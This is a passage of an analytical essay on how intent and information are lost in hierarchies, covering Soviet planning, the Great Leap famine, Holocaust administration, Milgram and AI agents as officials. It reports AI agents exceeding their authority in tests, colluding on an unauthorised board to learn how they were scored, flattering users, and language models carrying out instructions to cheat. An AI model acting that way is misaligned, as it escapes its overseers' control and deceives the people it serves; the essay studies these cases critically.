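With ten subordinates per superior, a staff of a million needs six layers. If each layer preserves a fraction α of the ruler's intent, and α is 0.9, the front line carries out 0.9⁶, or 53%, of what the ruler intended. If α is 0.99, it carries out 94%.

| Subordinates per superior | Layers needed for a million staff | Intent left if α = 0.9 | Intent left if α = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
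| 5 | 9 | 39% | 91% |
| 10 | 6 | 53% | 94% |
| 100 | 3 | 73% | 97% |

The table makes flat organisations look better than they are, because a superior with a hundred subordinates has little time for each of them. If cutting the number of subordinates per superior from ten to five raised α from 0.9 to 0.95, the taller organisation would preserve more of the intent, with 63% left after nine layers.

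Williamson argued that some loss occurs even when subordinates fully share their superior's aims. He relied on the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, who had people pass stories and drawings along a chain. In one chain of eighteen people, each copied the previous person's drawing, starting from an owl, and the last copy was recognisably a cat. According to Econlib's summary of his work, the economist Gordon Tullock called the same effect "whispering down the lane" and thought it got worse as messages became more complex.

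Williamson wanted to explain why firms don't grow forever. Each new layer of management lowers what the average worker contributes, while wages stay the same or rise, so at some size expansion is no longer profitable. A state doesn't face this limit as long as it can tax, so it can keep adding layers even when most of what it orders is lost as the orders pass down.

The formula assumes that nobody ever repairs a loss. In *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability*, van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn (2015) defend this assumption by asking how an instruction that one manager has garbled could reach the worker intact. It could if the worker also has the original in writing. The officials Weber described worked from files, and a printed decree has the same wording in a remote village as in the capital. Inspectors who skip layers also repair some of the loss.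 Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn also conclude from a computer simulation that every organisation must eventually become uncontrollable, even in a stable environment. A simulation can show only that this follows from its assumptions. The Catholic Church, which Weber counted among the early bureaucracies, is hard to reconcile with their conclusion.

Written orders can't remove the discretion of the people who apply them. Michael Lipsky argued in *Street-Level Bureaucracy* (1980) that teachers, police officers and welfare workers in effect make policy, because they have more cases than they have time for and must decide whom to help, whom to send away and when to overlook a rule. The formula counts all of this as lost intent. That is correct when a policeman takes a bribe, but a tax collector who spares a flooded village may be doing what the king would have wanted if he had known about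 the flood.

### Why the truth doesn't reach the top

A ruler can correct a badly executed order if he learns what went wrong. If each of six layers preserves 90% of the information it passes on, and reports lose as much on the way up as orders lose on the way down, 0.9¹², or 28%, remains after the round trip. Officials also have reasons to falsify reports.

On 21 December 1989, Nicolae Ceaușescu, the communist ruler of Romania, addressed a crowd that party officials had assembled to cheer him. It jeered instead, and film of the event shows his astonishment. Four days later, soldiers shot him and his wife. The more a ruler threatens his subjects, the less they dare to criticise him, and the less he knows about how much they support him. Ronald Wintrobe called this problem the dictator's dilemma in *The Political Economy of Dictatorship* (1998).

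*Is there really a dictator's dilemma?* (2025) presents a formal model in which heavy repression hides the ruler's popularity from the opposition as well as from him. He may then have to decide whether to mobilise his security forces without knowing if the threat is real. But people who hate him are also less likely to act if they each think they are alone, as Hume's argument about presumed opinion would predict. This ignorance can therefore protect a dictator for years, then suddenly stop protecting him when a jeering crowd shows people how many others hate him.

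Rulers can get some honesty from officials by paying for it. Dixit (2006) models officials who know what a public service costs when their ruler doesn't. To learn the true cost, the ruler has to let them keep some of the gains. A predatory ruler is less willing to share, so he limits the officials' gains by providing less of the service. He still learns the cost, but his subjects are worse off.

China's Great Leap Forward, Mao's campaign to industrialise within a few years, produced the deadliest case of false reporting. In 1958, local officials competed to announce record harvests, and the government claimed 375 million tonnes of grain. Later official figures put the true harvest at about 200 million. Modest exaggeration at each level of government is enough to produce an error of about this size. If commune, county, prefecture and province each add 17% to the figure they receive, the total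 comes out 87% too high.

The state then calculated its share from the inflated harvest reports. At a rate of 25%, a commune that grew 100 tonnes but reported 180 would owe 45 tonnes, leaving it with 55 instead of 75. Between 1957 and 1959 the national harvest fell from about 195 to 170 million tonnes, but state purchases rose from about 48 to 67 million.

Rigid procurement quotas contributed to the famine, as did false reports. *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) puts the death toll between 16.5 and 45 million and finds that death rates were higher in regions that grew more food per head. It attributes much of this to quotas that officials had fixed in advance and could not adjust to the actual harvest. Mao also had a chance to learn the truth when his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter to him in July 1959.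 Mao dismissed Peng and began a purge of people with similar views, which taught other officials not to report problems.

### Plans, prices and secrets

Soviet economic planning needed accurate reports every day. For each major product, planners in Moscow drew up a balance of expected supplies and needs, then gave factories targets that were supposed to make the two match. They usually set next year's target a little above this year's output. A manager who revealed spare capacity therefore got a harder target, so he hid it. Once he had a target, he had a strong incentive to overstate his output. In Uzbekistan in the late 1970s and early 1980s, officials reported hundreds of thousands of tonnes of cotton a year that nobody had grown, and Moscow paid for it.

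Managers thus understated in their reports what their factories could do and overstated what they had done. The amounts varied from one manager to the next, so planners could not correct the reports as easily as if everyone had exaggerated by 20%.

Economists had argued about whether planning could work. Ludwig von Mises claimed in 1920 that without markets for machines and materials, planners would have no prices for them and so couldn't tell which way of making something was cheapest. The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. It would announce a price for steel and tell managers to use the cheapest methods and expand output until the cost of making the last tonne equalled the price. It would then raise the price if steel ran short or lower it if steel piled up.

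Friedrich Hayek's *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945) shifted the argument from calculation to knowledge. Much of the knowledge needed to run an economy is local and short-lived, such as that a particular machine is idle this week or that a certain supplier can't be trusted. The people who know these things act on them, and prices pass the effects on to everyone else. Nobody could send all of this knowledge to a planning board, partly because much of it never becomes a statistic.

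Lange returned to the subject in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), writing that he could now put the equations on an electronic computer and have the answer in less than a second. This is a good reply to the objection that the arithmetic is too hard. It does little to answer Hayek, and it does nothing about false reporting like that of the Uzbek cotton officials, because a faster computer still gets the wrong answer if managers lie about the inputs.

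The Soviet state also kept information from its own officials. In *Secret Leviathan* (2023), the economic historian Mark Harrison argues that secrecy protected the regime but made the state less able to get things done. His earlier article, *Accounting for Secrets* (2013), measures part of this burden in the records of the Lithuanian branch of the KGB, the Soviet security police. Paperwork for tracking secret documents made up about a third of the branch's archived records from 1954 to 1982. The lists of secret papers were also secret, so officials had to track those too.

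Harrison also describes how, in the late 1940s, the authorities tightened the secrecy rules on the location of labour camps. The camps then struggled to order supplies or use a bank, because doing so meant disclosing where they were. Officials worked around the problem for years without solving it. The camps are better evidence of how secrecy interfered with ordinary work than the KGB estimate, which is based on only one branch of a security police force that surely handled more secrets than a civilian ministry.

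### Orders to machines

AI agents seem to solve the problem of control loss directly. In 2025, shortly before he joined the White House and became the main drafter of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, Dean Ball wrote that a chief executive's command loses fidelity at each link in the chain, whereas millions of agents could respond to it in unison. He noted that this technology was arriving just as Republicans were promoting the theory of a unitary executive, under which the president controls the whole executive branch. In the formula, reducing six layers to one means that an α of 0.9 preserves 90% of the intent instead of 53%.

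Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi quote Ball and disagree with him in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University. They regard AI as a social technology that, like markets and bureaucracies, makes a complicated society manageable by compressing it into summaries. All summaries leave things out, and people fight over what gets left out. Farrell and Shalizi also object that officials do far more than carry out finished plans. The Work Projects Administration, an American relief agency of the 1930s, had to choose between stimulating the economy and helping the unemployed immediately. Officials at every level of such an agency have to work out these conflicts as they go. A ruler can tell an AI model to balance two aims, but there is no agreed way to measure whether it has balanced them well.

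This is a strong objection to the hope that AI will replace good administration, but a weaker one to the fear that AI will help a tyrant. A tyrant who wants the bank accounts of 10,000 named opponents frozen by morning has no competing goals to balance, so he loses little by giving the order directly to a machine. He would still face all the conflicts that Farrell and Shalizi describe if he tried to run an economy or raise a generation of loyal subjects.

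Errors can also build up without layers of people. An AI agent that gets each step of a task right 99% of the time will complete 100 steps without a mistake only 37% of the time. Agents can catch and correct some of their own mistakes, so they do better than this, and they have improved quickly. But when one agent divides a large job among others, which divide it again, instructions and reports must again pass through layers.

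Copies of a single model also tend to make the same mistakes. A thousand district officers will interpret an unclear order in different ways, and some will get it right, so the ruler may notice that the districts differ. A million copies of one model may all misread the order in the same way, in which case comparing districts would not reveal the mistake.

Unusual cases are another weakness. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay draws on Ali Alkhatib and Michael Bernstein, who observed in 2019 that a human official can use an unusual case to reconsider what the rule is for, whereas an algorithm applies the boundary it has already learned, sometimes with great confidence. Agents built on today's language models are more flexible than the systems of 2019 because they can stop and ask, but they must first recognise that the case is unusual.

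Agents can also exceed their authority. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August that about 1,200 agents meant to work in isolation had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought the attack's main purpose was to find out how the test was scored. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests. In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the release of a new model that did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

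Most of this happened in tests that asked agents to attack computer systems, so it is weak evidence of how often an agent that processes permits would overstep. The Hugging Face case still gives reason to doubt that AI officials would be obedient. Soviet managers studied how the planners scored them. Rulers have long tried to keep officials apart so that they can't conspire, but in this case separation failed even among AI agents, which were supposed to be the easiest to keep apart.

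### What machines could tell a ruler

AI models can read the original records instead of summaries of summaries. Farrell and Shalizi imagine paperwork in a Nebraska field office that becomes valuable when combined with statistics from Florida and national data from Washington. No human official has time to look for such connections, but a language model could, and it can also use letters and inspection notes that were never turned into statistics. This answers part of Hayek's argument, though it doesn't help with knowledge that nobody wrote down.

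A ruler could also check one record against another. In 1959, a machine that compared harvest reports with rail shipments could have quickly spotted the exaggeration. Today, it could also use satellite images. But catching the exaggeration in 1959 probably wouldn't have saved anyone, since Peng Dehuai warned Mao in a letter and Mao punished him for it.

Officials will adapt as well. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay describes how China's leaders, frustrated by how little they knew about the provinces, promoted officials based on measures such as economic growth, and how the officials learned to manipulate the figures. If the leaders use a language model to evaluate those officials instead, the officials can have their staff write documents that it will rate highly. Neither side has an obvious advantage, since officials can use language models to write flattering documents and leaders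 can use them to look for flattery.

Censorship is harder to get around, because the missing information may not exist anywhere. Yang (2026), cited by Farrell and Shalizi, argues that authoritarian states suppress the open dissent from which a model could learn to predict unrest. Chinese models such as DeepSeek avoid direct answers about the Tiananmen Square massacre. If officials rely on models with such gaps, they may miss problems that the regime has forbidden anyone to mention. A ruler could keep an uncensored model for himself, but it would still have to learn about his country from what frightened people had written.

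Harrison's trade-off would also return. A model can connect everything the state knows only if it has access to all the state's secrets, and anyone who operates the model or breaks into it would have them too. A ruler who divides the records among separate models is safer from leaks but less well informed.

Language models can also flatter, though not out of fear. Developers train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, and people like to hear that they are right. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants of the time often shifted their answers towards the user's stated opinion, and that raters sometimes preferred a well-written flattering answer to a correct one. Developers have worked on the problem since, but a dictator who has his own model trained will probably approve the version he finds most agreeable. His engineers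 may not dare to show him another, in which case the dictator's dilemma starts with them.

### How fast governments will use AI

All this would matter less for now if governments adopted AI slowly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), expect AI's largest effects to take decades, because organisations have to change how they work before they can use an invention well. Electricity did little for productivity for nearly forty years after Edison opened his first power station, because factory owners first had to rebuild their plants around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect organisations to be especially cautious where mistakes are dangerous.

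Electricity may be too slow a comparison for AI, because software spreads faster than factory buildings. The comparison is weaker still for government, where much of the caution about adopting AI comes from courts, procurement rules, unions and experienced staff, which a ruler may be able to push aside. DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting project, used language models and agents for many open-ended tasks, often very badly, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute essay. Someone close to the project told one of the essay's authors that losing expert staff didn't matter because AI would match human abilities in 2026. A government that reasons this way can dismiss its officials long before machines can do their jobs.

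Repression may not require very capable AI. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) compares six AI systems in countries from the Netherlands to China, following each from its conception to its current use. It found that some features recurred under every kind of government, such as administrative data merged for police use and human checks that were mostly a formality. In Xinjiang, the Chinese authorities gathered data on Uyghurs with advanced cameras and recognition software, but used simple rules rather than sophisticated predictions to decide whom to detain. In Gaza, Israeli analysts were supposed to verify targets that a system called Lavender had picked out. According to investigative reports, they spent about 20 seconds on each person, although the system was wrong about 10% of the time.

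Amsterdam built a system to detect welfare fraud, tested it and found that it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often. After a series of audits, officials shut it down. It was the only one of the six systems that a government had formally dismantled.

The six systems that Sania and colleagues studied show that an unreliable system can go into use when the people it harms have no way to stop it. They can't show how common such abuse is, because the researchers chose cases with enough public documentation and looked for features that help authoritarian practices, leaving those that hinder them for later research. The caution that Narayanan and Kapoor expect depends on somebody having to answer for mistakes. A ruler who doesn't have to answer to detainees can automate their detention early and badly. He has more reason to wait before automating the army's pay, because he could lose his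 position over mistakes there.

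## What administration explains in the Holocaust, and what it does not

Between 1933 and 1945, Nazi Germany and its collaborators murdered close to six million Jews. Much of the work passed through ministries, tax offices and railway departments that had existed before Hitler. Some scholars conclude that modern administration made ordinary people capable of mass murder. Others think it mainly served people who already wanted to kill. If distance from the victims was the main thing that overcame moral restraint, AI systems that add more distance are dangerous in almost anyone's hands. If hatred and war were more important, the main danger is that a ruler could use AI to replace the people whose hatred was once needed.

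### Four steps and many offices

Raul Hilberg's *The Destruction of the European Jews* (1961) is the classic account of how the Holocaust was administered. *The Revised Hilberg*, a Museum of Tolerance review essay, summarises the process he described as four steps: definition, expropriation, concentration and annihilation.

The Nuremberg Laws of 1935 took full citizenship from Jews, but officials couldn't apply them without a definition of who was a Jew. Lawyers in the Interior Ministry settled on counting grandparents. The ministry classified anyone with three Jewish grandparents as a Jew. It classified people with two as Jews only in certain cases, for example if they belonged to a Jewish congregation or had a Jewish spouse. Nobody could test a grandparent's race, so the lawyers went by the grandparent's religion. The rule itself did no physical harm, but the drafters of every later decree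 could refer to it.

Expropriation required many more offices. Hilberg's chapter on it covers dismissals, forced sales of businesses, special taxes, blocked bank accounts, wage rules and, finally, starvation measures. After the pogrom of November 1938, the government fined the Jews a billion marks, and ordinary tax offices collected the money as a percentage of each family's declared assets. Under a decree of November 1941, any Jew who took up residence abroad forfeited his property to the state. The finance offices applied this decree to people the police had deported.

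In occupied Poland, German administrators drove Jews from their homes into ghettos and controlled their food. They used public health as one excuse. *Before thalidomide*, an article about a German physician who worked in the Białystok District, describes how the occupiers used the risk of typhus as a pretext for violence. Crowding hungry people into a few streets made typhus more likely to spread.

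For the last step, deportation, the state railway charged the SS passenger fares: a one-way third-class ticket for each adult, half price for children under ten and a discount for groups of 400 or more. The victims paid for part of their own transport. According to Yad Vashem's *Malice in Action*, the security police funded deportations partly from sales of seized property, collections from the deportees and the funds of the Jews' own national association.

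Hilberg wrote that the bureaucracy had "no master plan, no fundamental blueprint", but he thought a destruction process had an inherent pattern that determined the order of its steps. According to Reviews in History, his essential thesis was that the bureaucracy itself drove the policy forward, more and more radically.

The pattern is partly a matter of logic, since nobody can confiscate Jewish property before deciding who is Jewish. But the fourth step, killing, doesn't follow logically from the third, confinement. In 1942, the United States government identified about 120,000 people of Japanese descent, forced them from their homes and businesses and confined them in camps, but did not go on to kill them. The steps weren't all necessary either. In the Soviet territories that Germany invaded in 1941, mobile squads often shot Jews within days or weeks of arriving, before anyone had set up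 a ghetto.

Hilberg's sources may also have biased his conclusions. Berg (2011) notes that Hilberg set out to reconstruct events exclusively from the perpetrators' documents. Clerks produce more documents than gunmen do, so a historian who relies on files will see a great deal of administrative work.

### Bauman on distance and the division of labour

The sociologist Zygmunt Bauman drew a much more general lesson in *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989). He argued that people feel moral responsibility most strongly towards those they can see, and that modern organisation puts a long chain of people between an act and its result. One official drafts a definition, another values a house and a third finds an available locomotive. None of these tasks is cruel in itself, and each official judges himself by whether he did his task accurately and on time. He can also tell himself that the decision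 lies with somebody else. On this view, the regime didn't need officials to hate anyone, and it didn't have to overcome their moral objections, because little in their work felt wrong to them.

Official language helped to conceal the killing, because an official could initial a memo on the "Jewish Question" without mentioning death. *The War against the Jews, 1933-1945*, which the Posen Library excerpts, treats "Final Solution of the Jewish Question" as a bureaucratic code name built on an older euphemism.

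Bauman also borrowed an argument about scale from the psychologists John Sabini and Maury Silver. The rioters of November 1938 killed roughly a hundred Jews. At a hundred a day, killing six million people would take 164 years. The argument is that mobs get tired and some of their members take pity on a neighbour's child, so only an organisation can keep killing after the anger has passed.

Bauman's account is a very good fit for the man who found the locomotive, and it explains how the regime got useful work from people who were merely indifferent to Jews. It fits Adolf Eichmann, the SS officer who organised deportations, less well, though he is the official people most often cite in its support. Arendt watched his trial in 1961, where he had every reason to pose as a clerk, and coined the phrase "the banality of evil" for his apparent thoughtlessness. But in taped conversations with a sympathetic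 journalist in Argentina in the 1950s, Eichmann is a proud and convinced Nazi who regrets that he didn't finish exterminating the Jews.

### Breakdown, compartments and the mainstream

Elias, whose mother the Nazis murdered, saw the Holocaust as a collapse of modern civilisation. He had argued in *The Civilizing Process* that a monopoly of force makes daily life safe and predictable, and that over generations people living under one learn to restrain their impulses and sympathise with a wider range of people. In *The Germans*, published fifty years later, he described Nazism as the "deepest regression" from this process. According to Kallis, in *'Counter-spurt' but not 'de-civilization'*, Elias thought that Germany's unusually troubled path to a central state had left its middle class weak. The First World War and the turmoil of the Weimar Republic then made a militaristic outlook acceptable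 to much of the population.

But the monopoly of force had not broken down by the time of the death camps. Private armies had fought in the streets of Weimar Germany, but by 1942 Hitler's government controlled armed force more firmly than most governments ever do. Delmotte and Majastre (2017), in *Violence and Civilité*, point out that Elias seldom treated the monopoly as a danger to the people living under it. He worried mainly about war between states.

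The Dutch sociologist Abram de Swaan addressed this problem in 2001 by arguing that a regime can keep most of society orderly while it sets up compartments, meaning particular places and times in which its men may do anything they like to one category of victim. A guard can beat prisoners to death during his shift and then give up his seat on the tram home. The regime first separates the victims from everybody else in law, in housing and in people's minds. On this account, Hilberg's first three steps had a second purpose, which was to create that separation. De Swaan's account seems to explain better than the others how savagery existed alongside tax offices that still worked normally.

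Kallis objects to the word "breakdown" for another reason. He distinguishes the values that politicians, schools and newspapers officially uphold from what people actually find acceptable. After 1918, the victorious powers made several new or enlarged states promise equal rights to their minorities, and many citizens of those states resented it. Hungary limited minority enrolment at its universities in 1920, and its education ministry later set the Jewish quota at 6%. Poland renounced its minority treaty in 1934. In 1938, a Romanian government revoked the citizenship of hundreds of thousands of Jews. Kallis argues that fascists offered people who resented minority rights a limited licence to break the taboo on violence, which still applied among members of the national community. Fascists presented the persecution of Jews as a defensive war, and most societies already permit killing in war.

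His examples show that exclusion had wide support outside Germany, but they are weaker evidence of a wish for murder. The decision to exterminate came from Berlin. Hungary had restricted its Jewish students for 24 years before the mass deportations to Auschwitz, which began only after Germany occupied the country in 1944. Raulet (2009), in *Pouvoir et Progrès*, criticises Elias for accepting the old idea that Germany followed a special path to Nazism. But the historian Nikolaus Wachsmann still defends the idea for the concentration camps, which he considers "largely made in Germany", as *Europe and Germany's Age of Catastrophe, 1914–1950* reports.

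### Killing at close range

In *Ordinary Men* (1992), a study of Reserve Police Battalion 101, Christopher Browning tested whether most people needed distance from their victims to be able to kill them. The battalion's nearly 500 men were mostly middle-aged, working-class or lower-middle-class reservists from Hamburg, too old for the army. On 13 July 1942, their commander, Wilhelm Trapp, told them they were to shoot the Jewish women, children and old people of the Polish town of Józefów. He then offered to excuse any of the older men who didn't feel up to it.

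About a dozen stepped forward. The rest helped to kill around 1,500 people. Many of these men walked a victim into the forest, held a rifle to the person's neck and fired. Browning estimated that between 10% and 20% of the men in the firing squads eventually got out of shooting by asking to be excused, hiding or dawdling. By the end of 1943, the battalion had shot at least 38,000 Jews and put another 45,000 on trains to Treblinka.

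The men who did the shooting at Józefów stood so close that their victims' blood covered their uniforms, so distance can't explain what they did. Threats don't explain it either. After the war, defence lawyers searched for a case in which the regime had severely punished someone for refusing to shoot unarmed civilians, and found none. Browning gave most weight to conformity, since a man who stepped out left the shooting to his comrades. Daniel Goldhagen, who used many of the same interrogation records in *Hitler's Willing Executioners* (1996), blamed a murderous antisemitism that he thought most Germans shared. That doesn't easily account for the Lithuanians, Ukrainians and Romanians who also took part. Browning's explanation leaves open why nearly everyone treated shooting Jews as a duty in the first place.

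Later events give Bauman's argument some support. The shooting at Józefów upset the men badly. Afterwards, their superiors gave much of the shooting to auxiliaries recruited in Soviet territory and used the battalion more for clearing ghettos and loading trains, which the men found easier. The men had shown that they could kill at close range, but distance made the killing less unpleasant and therefore easier to sustain.

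Shooting accounted for a large share of the killing. Hilberg counted about 5.1 million Jewish dead and attributed more than 1.3 million, or about a quarter, to open-air shootings. Other estimates put the shootings nearer two million out of six million. Schlott's *With a Penetrating Gaze from the Sidelines* recounts that in the town of Buczacz the Germans combined deportations with repeated shootings, and that in a final campaign in 1943 the killers beat 600 Jews to death in the streets. Schlott writes that the same kind of thing happened in a thousand places in eastern Europe.

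### Killing rates in 1942 and 1994

Organisation might still explain the speed of the killing. In *Quantifying the Holocaust*, Stone (2019) estimated how many Jews the Nazis killed per day during Operation Reinhard, the murder of about 1.7 million Jews from German-occupied Poland. The Nazis destroyed most of the camps' records, so he used the historian Yitzhak Arad's list of about 500 train transports from some 400 Jewish communities. He found that the Nazis killed about 1.47 million Jews in a hundred days from late July 1942, or 14,700 a day, including those shot away from the camps. In an article for The Conversation, he explains that the killing peaked after Hitler ordered it to speed up, and slowed only when hardly any Jews remained in the area.

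These months are the best evidence for the administrative thesis. Officials had to fit the trains into a wartime timetable, empty the towns in sequence and keep three camps from receiving more people than they could kill. But mass shootings continued alongside the deportations. *An Epidemiological Perspective on the Investigation of Genocide* (Tammes, 2022) cites Stone's figure of about 360,000 Jews shot in Ukraine, southern Russia and Białystok between August and November.

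Stone compared his estimate with the killing rate in Rwanda, where Hutu extremists and those who joined them killed up to 800,000 people, mostly members of the Tutsi minority, in about a hundred days in 1994. That is up to about 8,000 a day, a little over half the German rate. Tammes objects that a daily count depends on the size of the group under attack. He instead calculated mortality rates by dividing the number of deaths by the months each member of the group was alive during the killing, added up across all members.

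| | Holocaust, August–October 1942 | Rwanda, April–July 1994 |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths per day | 14,700 | 8,000 |
| Deaths per 1,000 people per month | 223 | 396 |

By this measure, the killing in Rwanda was 1.8 times as intense as the Holocaust at its peak. Over the whole period from March 1942 to November 1944, Tammes puts the Holocaust rate at 85. His Holocaust figures cover only people the Nazis eventually killed. Including survivors would lower the rates, so he probably understates the gap. About 14% of Rwanda's Tutsi survived, compared with about 28% of Jews in the Netherlands, which had an efficient civil service. The most intense period of deporting and killing Jews from the Netherlands lasted five times as long as the genocide in Rwanda.

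The killers in Rwanda had no gas chambers or deportation trains. Soldiers used guns and grenades against large groups sheltering in churches and stadiums, but much of the killing was done with machetes and clubs. The political scientist Scott Straus interviewed 210 convicted perpetrators and estimated that between 175,000 and 210,000 people had taken part. Most told him they joined because other Hutu pressed them to or because they feared the advancing Tutsi-led rebel army. Convicts have reason to play down their hatred, but the number of participants alone refutes the argument that only impersonal killing can reach such a scale. At Rwanda's rate of 8,000 deaths a day, killing six million people would take about two years, not 164.

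Rwanda, however, had a dense local administration, which had long called villagers out for compulsory communal work. In many places, mayors and councillors used the same meetings and chain of command to send people out to kill. In Butare, the prefect opposed the killing and largely held it off across the prefecture for about two weeks. Then the government dismissed him, the president came to urge people to get to work, and the massacres began.

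Administration therefore both coordinated people and kept some of them away from the victims, two effects that Bauman's argument treats as one. The coordination mattered in both Germany and Rwanda, but the distance hardly existed in Rwanda and was absent from much of the Holocaust. Organisation explains how the Nazi regime found, robbed and deported Jews in countries from Norway to Greece, and how it killed so many in the autumn of 1942. It doesn't explain why the regime chose Jews as its victims, for which one needs Nazi ideology, or the timing, which depended heavily on the war. It also doesn't explain why men shot Jews in the forest at Józefów when they could have stepped out.

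### What Milgram's participants obeyed

Bauman devoted a chapter to Stanley Milgram, the Yale psychologist who tried to measure obedience in a laboratory in the early 1960s. Milgram told participants they were helping with memory research. Each was told to give another volunteer, the learner, an electric shock for every wrong answer, in steps of 15 volts up to 450. The learner was an actor and the shocks weren't real. If a participant hesitated, the experimenter used four set phrases, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on".

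In the best-known version of Milgram's experiment, 26 of 40 men continued to the highest shock. Milgram then varied the setup, with 40 people in each of these versions.

| Arrangement | Share who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| Learner in the next room, pounding on the wall | 65% |
| Learner in the same room | 40% |
| Participant must press the learner's hand onto a plate | 30% |
| Experimenter gives his orders by telephone | about 21% |
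| Two other "teachers" (actors) refuse to go on | 10% |
| Participant does a side task while someone else gives the shocks | 93% |

The first three rows and the last are what Bauman would expect, since obedience fell as the victim came nearer and was highest when someone else pressed the switch. But the largest drops came when the authority was far away or when colleagues rebelled. Some participants who took orders by telephone lied to the experimenter and gave weaker shocks than he had ordered. Distance therefore also weakens a commander's control over the people he depends on, which may be why Trapp's superiors wanted officers on the spot.

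Alexander Haslam and Stephen Reicher think obedience is the wrong word for what Milgram found. Their account, engaged followership, is that participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and believed in the value of his research. The experimenter's fourth phrase, the only one that is plainly an order, was the least effective. When Jerry Burger repeated part of the study in 2009, stopping at 150 volts for ethical reasons, every participant who heard that phrase refused to continue. People in Milgram's studies also told him afterwards that they had been glad to help science.

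This reinterpretation fits the history better than blind obedience does. Nazi officials often went beyond their orders because they thought they knew what Hitler would want, which the historian Ian Kershaw called "working towards the Führer", a phrase from the period. The laboratory evidence has another weakness, because some participants suspected that the shocks were fake. A later analysis of Milgram's files by Gina Perry and colleagues found that those who believed the learner was in pain were more likely to stop, so the 65% probably overestimates how many people would knowingly torture a stranger.

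### Cheating through a machine

Unlike engaged followers, machines don't have to believe in anything to follow instructions. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports a series of experiments that compared machines and people who received the same dishonest instructions. The experiments used a game in which a participant watches a die roll and reports the number, earning one cent for a one and up to six cents for a six, so participants can earn more by lying.

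In the first study, 597 Americans either reported ten rolls themselves or had a simple program do it. Those who used the program either wrote rules for what it should report for each roll, chose a set of example reports for it to learn from, or turned a dial with seven settings between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit". About 95% of those who reported for themselves were honest, compared with about 75% of those who wrote rules, about 50% of those who chose examples, and about 15% of those who used the dial. A second study of 801 people, who could choose whether to delegate, gave very similar results among those who did.

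Köbis and colleagues think that the vaguer methods spared people the discomfort of spelling out a lie. That is plausible, but the dial exaggerates the effect because only one of its seven settings counted as honest. If people had turned it at random, 14% would have counted as honest. The pattern also held for the size of the reported rolls, but that check can't settle the matter, because a random setting inflates the rolls too. The result for written rules is less open to this objection, because people had to state the lie number by number. Honesty still fell to 75%, from 95% when people reported for themselves.

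In the third study, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language, some for a human and some for a language model, and 975 others acted as the human agents. The writers didn't ask machines to cheat significantly more than they asked people to. The fourth study replaced the die with a tax on earnings that went to the Red Cross, and the writers wanted machines to declare slightly less income than they wanted people to declare, 83% against 85%.

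Across the two tasks, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully, although they lost money by refusing. The language models carried out about 95% in the die game and about 60% in the tax task. The gap remained when machines got the instructions meant for people and people got those meant for machines. Warnings against dishonesty reduced the models' compliance, but a general reminder about fairness had little effect on three of the four models. The most effective warning was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's message.

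Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found more cooperation when people let artificial agents play for them in a game about averting a shared loss. In an older experiment by Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber, cited in the same article, people who had to share money through human agents tended to pick the agents who gave away least, so people could use others to avoid feeling selfish even without machines.

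### Ordering harm through AI

The 2025 study tested GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3. Developers have since replaced all four, and newer models may refuse more often. This would make little difference to a ruler, because a model's refusals depend on its developer's training and rules, and whoever controls the model can change both. The most effective safeguard in the study was a sentence added to the user's request, and a ruler who wants the harm done will leave that sentence out.

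The experiments show most clearly that AI can remove the subordinate's chance to refuse. This would help some tyrants more than others. Trapp's superiors had enough men, and replacing them with more obedient ones would have added little to what the battalion did. A ruler with a mass movement behind him, in wartime and with a despised minority to blame, can probably find enough killers. Obedient machines would matter much more to a ruler who has none of these things. Machines would also not resist orders as the prefect of Butare did unless somebody had designed them to.

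Distance would also increase, but at the top of the chain. A minister who tells an AI system to clear a district by a certain date doesn't have to specify how, much like the participant who turned the dial towards profit. He may then blame the system. Carnegie Council's *Are We Automating the Banality and Radicality of Evil?* (2023) uses the term "moral outsourcing", coined by the data scientist Rumman Chowdhury, for shifting blame from people to an algorithm. The essay also suggests that AI in general encourages the thoughtlessness Arendt described, but this claim is so broad that it would apply to almost any office software. Köbis and colleagues note that delegating to machines may leave more evidence than delegating to people, which would weaken the minister's excuse. A court that obtained a log of his instruction could use it to convict him.

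We can't infer from these results how likely atrocities are. The participants played for a few cents, nobody got hurt, and they made their choices alone, without comrades or superiors watching. More fundamentally, somebody who cheats at dice knows that cheating is wrong and looks for a way to feel less bad about it, whereas many of the perpetrators in Germany and Rwanda thought they were defending their people. We can't learn anything about those perpetrators from an experiment on dishonesty.

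AI could take over some of Hilberg's steps much sooner than others. AI agents can already do much of the office work in definition and expropriation. Few German officials refused that work, so automating it would remove only a weak restraint, though it would let a much smaller government attempt the same thing. The shooting and the clearing of ghettos gave people the strongest reasons to refuse, but they are physical work, which is being automated more slowly than office work.

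## Censuses, registers and identity papers

Lawyers decided which grandparents made someone a Jew, but the police also needed names and addresses, which other officials had to find in existing records or collect. How easily they could do so depended on the population's legibility. The political scientist James Scott used this term in *Seeing Like a State* (1998) for how far officials have named, counted and recorded a population so that they can act on it. In 1940, the Dutch population was among the most legible in Europe, and about three quarters of the country's Jews died under German occupation, a far higher share than in Belgium or France. Many historians have connected the two facts, but the connection is hard to prove.

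### Making a population legible

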